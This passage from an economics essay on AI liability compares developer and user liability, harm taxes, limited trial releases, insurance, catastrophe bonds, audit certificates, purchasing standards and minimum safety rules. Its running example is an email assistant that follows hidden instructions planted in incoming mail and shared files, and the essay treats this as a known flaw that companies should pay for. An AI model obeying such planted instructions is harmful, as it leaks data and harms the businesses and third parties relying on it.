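At 50%, for example, a liable developer would raise reliability to about 63%, which isn't enough to make up for the missing checks. As AI improves, checking matters less and the argument for making developers pay gets stronger.

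If the physician could see how reliable the system was, making her liable would be the best rule at every level, because she would pay more for a better system and the developer would have a reason to build one. The best rule therefore depends on whether the user can check the output and can see how careful the developer has been.

A lawyer can look up a case that a chatbot cites, so there is a good argument for making the lawyer pay if the case doesn't exist. A wholesaler that uses an AI assistant can't inspect every incoming email for hidden instructions or see how well the assistant was trained, so the companies that sold the assistant should pay for the harm those instructions cause. The standard contracts that the Future of Life Institute examined instead protected developers from liability. In the economic model, a developer with that protection makes no improvements at all. This is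 too pessimistic, because the model includes only one sale, while real developers hope to sell to the same customer again.

Tsoy's finding that moving liability from vendors to the developer would not help seems to contradict this. The results differ because, in Tsoy's model, vendors know how much safety work the developer has done and pay for it through their fees.

One compromise is to make the developer pay only if the user checked the output. But users might then check just to escape liability, and they would have to prove in court that they had checked. Once a system became good enough that nobody bothered to check, its developer would no longer be liable and would lose its reason to improve the system.

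The EU has moved towards making sellers pay for harm caused by their AI products. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software and AI, and victims don't have to prove that the producer was careless. But the EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to hold operators of AI systems responsible. Some sellers accept liability voluntarily. In 2023, Microsoft promised to protect paying customers against copyright claims over the output of its AI software. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) reports that some AI providers offer unlimited indemnities to keep up their sales.

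Liability doesn't help a victim if the liable company can't pay. Hay and Spier, cited by De Chiara and colleagues, suggested making the manufacturer cover whatever the user can't. If a leak cost third parties $10 million and the wholesaler had only $2 million, the vendor would owe the other $8 million, giving it a reason to make its product safe for customers with few assets. If the vendor is small too, some of the harm remains uncovered, and the law has to include rules that apply before harm occurs.

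### Taxes and required tests

When victims don't sue, a tax equal to the harm a product does to others could take the place of lawsuits. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) examine whether such a tax would make a developer test its product properly. In their model, a developer can release a product to everyone at once or try it on a limited group first, which helps it decide whether to release the product widely or withdraw it.

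Suppose a developer sells its product for $50, which is what it is worth to a user, and each user causes an expected $80 of harm, spread evenly over a million people. Society would want a trial first, because the expected harm is greater than the benefit. But the developer is one of the million, so its own share of the $80 is far less than a cent. If it counts only that share, it releases the product to everyone, and it would run a trial first only if the expected harm exceeded $50 million per user.

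A tax on the harm that actually occurs would solve the problem if everyone agreed about the risk. But a developer that underestimates the harm at $30 per user also expects a tax of $30 per user, and still releases the product. It pays the higher tax only after people have been harmed.

The regulator could instead base the tax on its own estimate of the expected harm, $80 per user, which would stop an immediate release to everyone. But the tax also has to lead developers to choose the right trial size. An optimistic developer wants to include too many people because it thinks the trial will probably go well and lead to large sales. To correct this, the regulator would need to know how optimistic each developer was, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. With a single tax rate, some trials would be too large and others too small.

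Guerreiro and colleagues propose a rule that works without this knowledge. When the risk is uncertain enough, the regulator limits how many people can take part in a trial, then uses the results to approve the product or order its withdrawal. In their model, the rule achieves the best possible outcome even if the developer is too small to pay for the harm.

An earlier version of the paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), found instead that neither approval nor required testing was enough on its own, but that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap. In that version, developers also chose how novel a product to build, and under an approval rule they still built products that were too risky. The 2026 version starts with a finished product and adds disagreement about its risks. Together, the two versions suggest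 that approval can control what developers release, while liability still helps influence what they build.

The later model treats the regulator's estimate of the risk as correct, which favours regulation. Guerreiro and colleagues' rule also depends on being able to withdraw a product. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so for these models the rule reduces to allowing or forbidding the release.

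When a risk has already been demonstrated, the second stage matters more than the first. Developers already know that email assistants follow instructions from strangers, so another trial would add little unless somebody could act on the result. A small trial might also understate the risk, because attackers have little reason to target a product with few users.

Regulators have run similar trials, known as sandboxes. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced one for financial products in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since followed. American and German authorities use sandboxes for self-driving cars, and the EU's AI Act also provides for them. These programmes show that the trials are practical, but not how much harm they prevent. Developers sometimes limit a release voluntarily. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected users access to its Claude Mythos model, under a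 programme called Project Glasswing, to learn about the model's risks before a wider release.

### Insurance and catastrophe bonds

An insurer has to price a risk before covering it. The vendor of the email assistant expects to bear $1 million of the $10 million of harm, so an insurer that adds 20% for its own costs and profit would charge the vendor $1.2 million. If the insurer dropped this charge for vendors that blocked shared files, this fix would save the vendor $1.2 million, which is still less than the $2 million it would cost in work and lost sales. But if the law doubled the vendor's share of the harm, the premium would be $2.4 million and the fix would pay for itself, so insurance works best alongside liability.

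An insurance premium may also correct a company's judgement of risk. A manager who has got used to a flaw can ignore a small chance of a lawsuit more easily than a bill from an insurer, which has no reason to share the manager's optimism.

But the premium has to depend on what the vendor does. A fully insured vendor that pays the same premium with or without the fix has less reason to make the fix than it would without insurance. Tomei and colleagues cite cyber insurance as a precedent, because insurers charge more to companies with weak security or refuse to cover them. They also describe commercial property owners who responded to rising premiums by installing new roofs. Some of these owners also lowered their premiums by agreeing to pay more of any loss themselves, which doesn't protect a building. Tomei and colleagues rely on comparisons like these because they have no measurements of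 how insurance affects AI companies.

AI is harder to insure than buildings because so many products share the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are unrelated, the insurer will pay about $10 million and almost never more than $20 million. If they all depend on one flaw in one model, the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion. The expected loss is the same in both cases, but few insurers could survive a $1 billion payout.

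Guerreiro and colleagues report that by May 2026 major insurers were trying to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies. They see this as a sign of how uncertain the risks are and how much people disagree about them. A few companies have begun to sell cover specifically for AI, but a business can't assume that its ordinary policy covers a leak by an AI assistant. An exclusion gives a business that can afford the loss more reason to be careful, because it would have to pay for the loss itself. But it also removes the premium, from which the business could have judged the size of the risk, and victims of a business that can't pay may get nothing.

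Catastrophe bonds could cover losses too large for insurers. Insurers already use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. An AI developer would sell bonds to investors and put the money in a protected account. The money would go to the victims if a defined disaster occurred; otherwise, investors would get it back with interest.

The interest rate would reflect investors' estimate of the risk. If a safe investment pays 4% and investors see a 5% chance of losing everything within a year, they need about 9.5% to match the safe return on average. If the developer could convince them that the chance was only 2%, they would need about 6.1%, saving the developer roughly $3.4 million a year on a $100 million bond. In practice, investors would want more because they dislike large losses.

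The developer could also get a lower rate by defining the disaster so narrowly that the bond would almost never pay out. Investors would be happy with that, and victims would have no say. Even an honest definition may not match the losses, and Tomei and colleagues give the example of the outage caused by a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike. A bond that paid out only after a national disaster would be no use to the restaurant owner.

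### Certificates and purchasing standards

Tomei and colleagues argue that certificates based on independent audits can help buyers recognise secure products without revealing vendors' trade secrets.

How much a certificate helps depends on how many bad products pass the audit. In the earlier market, half the assistants are secure and worth $100 to a buyer, half are insecure and worth $40, and a secure one costs $80 to make. If every secure assistant and 30% of the insecure ones pass, a certified assistant is worth about $86 on average, and secure vendors can stay in business. If 60% of the insecure ones pass, the average falls to $77.50, which is less than a secure assistant costs to make. To keep secure vendors in business, the audit has to fail at least half of the insecure products, or two-thirds if it costs $5 per sale.

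Vendors usually choose and pay their auditors, who may be lenient in the hope of repeat business. A neutral body could assign auditors instead. The auditor's certificate also has to cover how the AI behaves, which the data-security certificates that many vendors offer do not. Companies must also be prevented from hiding bad results, which employers in New York were able to do.

A purchasing standard changes F, because a vendor that leaves the flaw open loses a customer. If blocking shared files costs the vendor $1 million in work and $1 million in lost sales to other buyers, but keeps a federal contract worth $2.5 million in profit, the vendor gains $500,000 from the fix and would make it even if it bore none of the harm. Other customers and people like the restaurant owner would also benefit, unless the vendor made a separate version for the government.

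There is little evidence so far on whether purchasing standards change what vendors do. The GovAI Coalition's form has often failed to produce performance results, and the federal clause on language models is too new to tell whether vendors have changed their products in response. Small buyers can copy such standards, but a vendor has much less to lose by refusing a small buyer's terms.

### Minimum safety levels

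A regulator could also require every product to meet a minimum safety standard. In Tsoy's model of a developer and competing vendors, the rule's effect depends on which of them it covers.

A rule that makes the developer do more safety training may leave the product no safer, because the vendors cut their own contribution to match. Requiring more safety training in the finished product than the vendors would have chosen does make it safer, because they have to supply whatever the developer doesn't. In the model, this second kind of rule never reduces the developer's investment.

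A strict minimum can make the product unprofitable. In the invented example below, a vendor saves $420,000 by using AI, before training and accident costs. Doubling the training halves the cost of accidents, and the vendor bears a quarter of that cost. For simplicity, the vendor does all the training itself and pays no fee.

| Training examples | Training cost | Accident cost to the vendor | Vendor's net gain | Society's net gain |
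|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (vendor's own choice) | $100,000 | $100,000 | $220,000 | −$80,000 |
| 2,000 | $200,000 | $50,000 | $170,000 | $20,000 |
| 4,000 | $400,000 | $25,000 | −$5,000 | −$80,000 |

A minimum of 2,000 turns a harmful product into a slightly beneficial one. A minimum of 4,000 makes the vendor give up AI, which is better for society than no rule but worse than the minimum of 2,000. Tsoy finds that a strict enough rule could slow AI adoption in this way, and that a strict rule on the developer could drive the developer out of the market. The regulator therefore needs a good estimate of the harm and the cost of reducing it.

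In the model, fines for accidents also increase safety investment, but they reduce profits. Subsidies for safety work lower its cost and leave companies better off, but somebody has to fund them. A subsidy could also pay the developer for the better safety training that vendors fail to fund together.

Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, which is hard to believe given New York's experience. The results also depend on the model's assumptions about the market. Tsoy notes that in a model by Laufer and colleagues, with a single vendor and a different cost formula, weak safety rules reduced safety investment. That doesn't happen in Tsoy's model.

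### The measures compared

| Measure | Term it changes | Strength of evidence | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication deadline | Raises s | Fairly good for ordinary software, weak for AI | Attackers learn of a flaw before anyone can fix it |
| Developer or vendor liability | Raises s | Mainly theory | Users stop checking, or the company can't pay |
| User liability | Raises the user's share, not the developer's | Mainly theory | Developers neglect safety work that users can't see |
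| Tax on harm | Raises s | Theory | Optimistic developers underestimate the bill |
| Required trial and approval | Raises q × P for an unapproved release | Theory; sandboxes show that trials are practical | The trial misses the danger, or nobody can withdraw the product |
| Insurance | Turns s × H into a premium | Comparisons with other industries | Insurers exclude AI, or ignore precautions when setting the price |
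| Catastrophe bond | Turns part of s × H into an interest rate | Theory, plus use for natural disasters | The definition of a disaster is too narrow |
| Certificate | Raises s and lowers F | Weak | Too many bad products pass |
| Purchasing standard | Lowers F | Weak; the federal clause is very new | Buyers don't check, or have too little bargaining power |
| Minimum safety level | Raises q × P | Theory that assumes perfect enforcement | The minimum is too strict, or nobody enforces it |
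| Subsidy for safety work | Lowers C | Theory | It costs public money and may pay for work companies would have done anyway |
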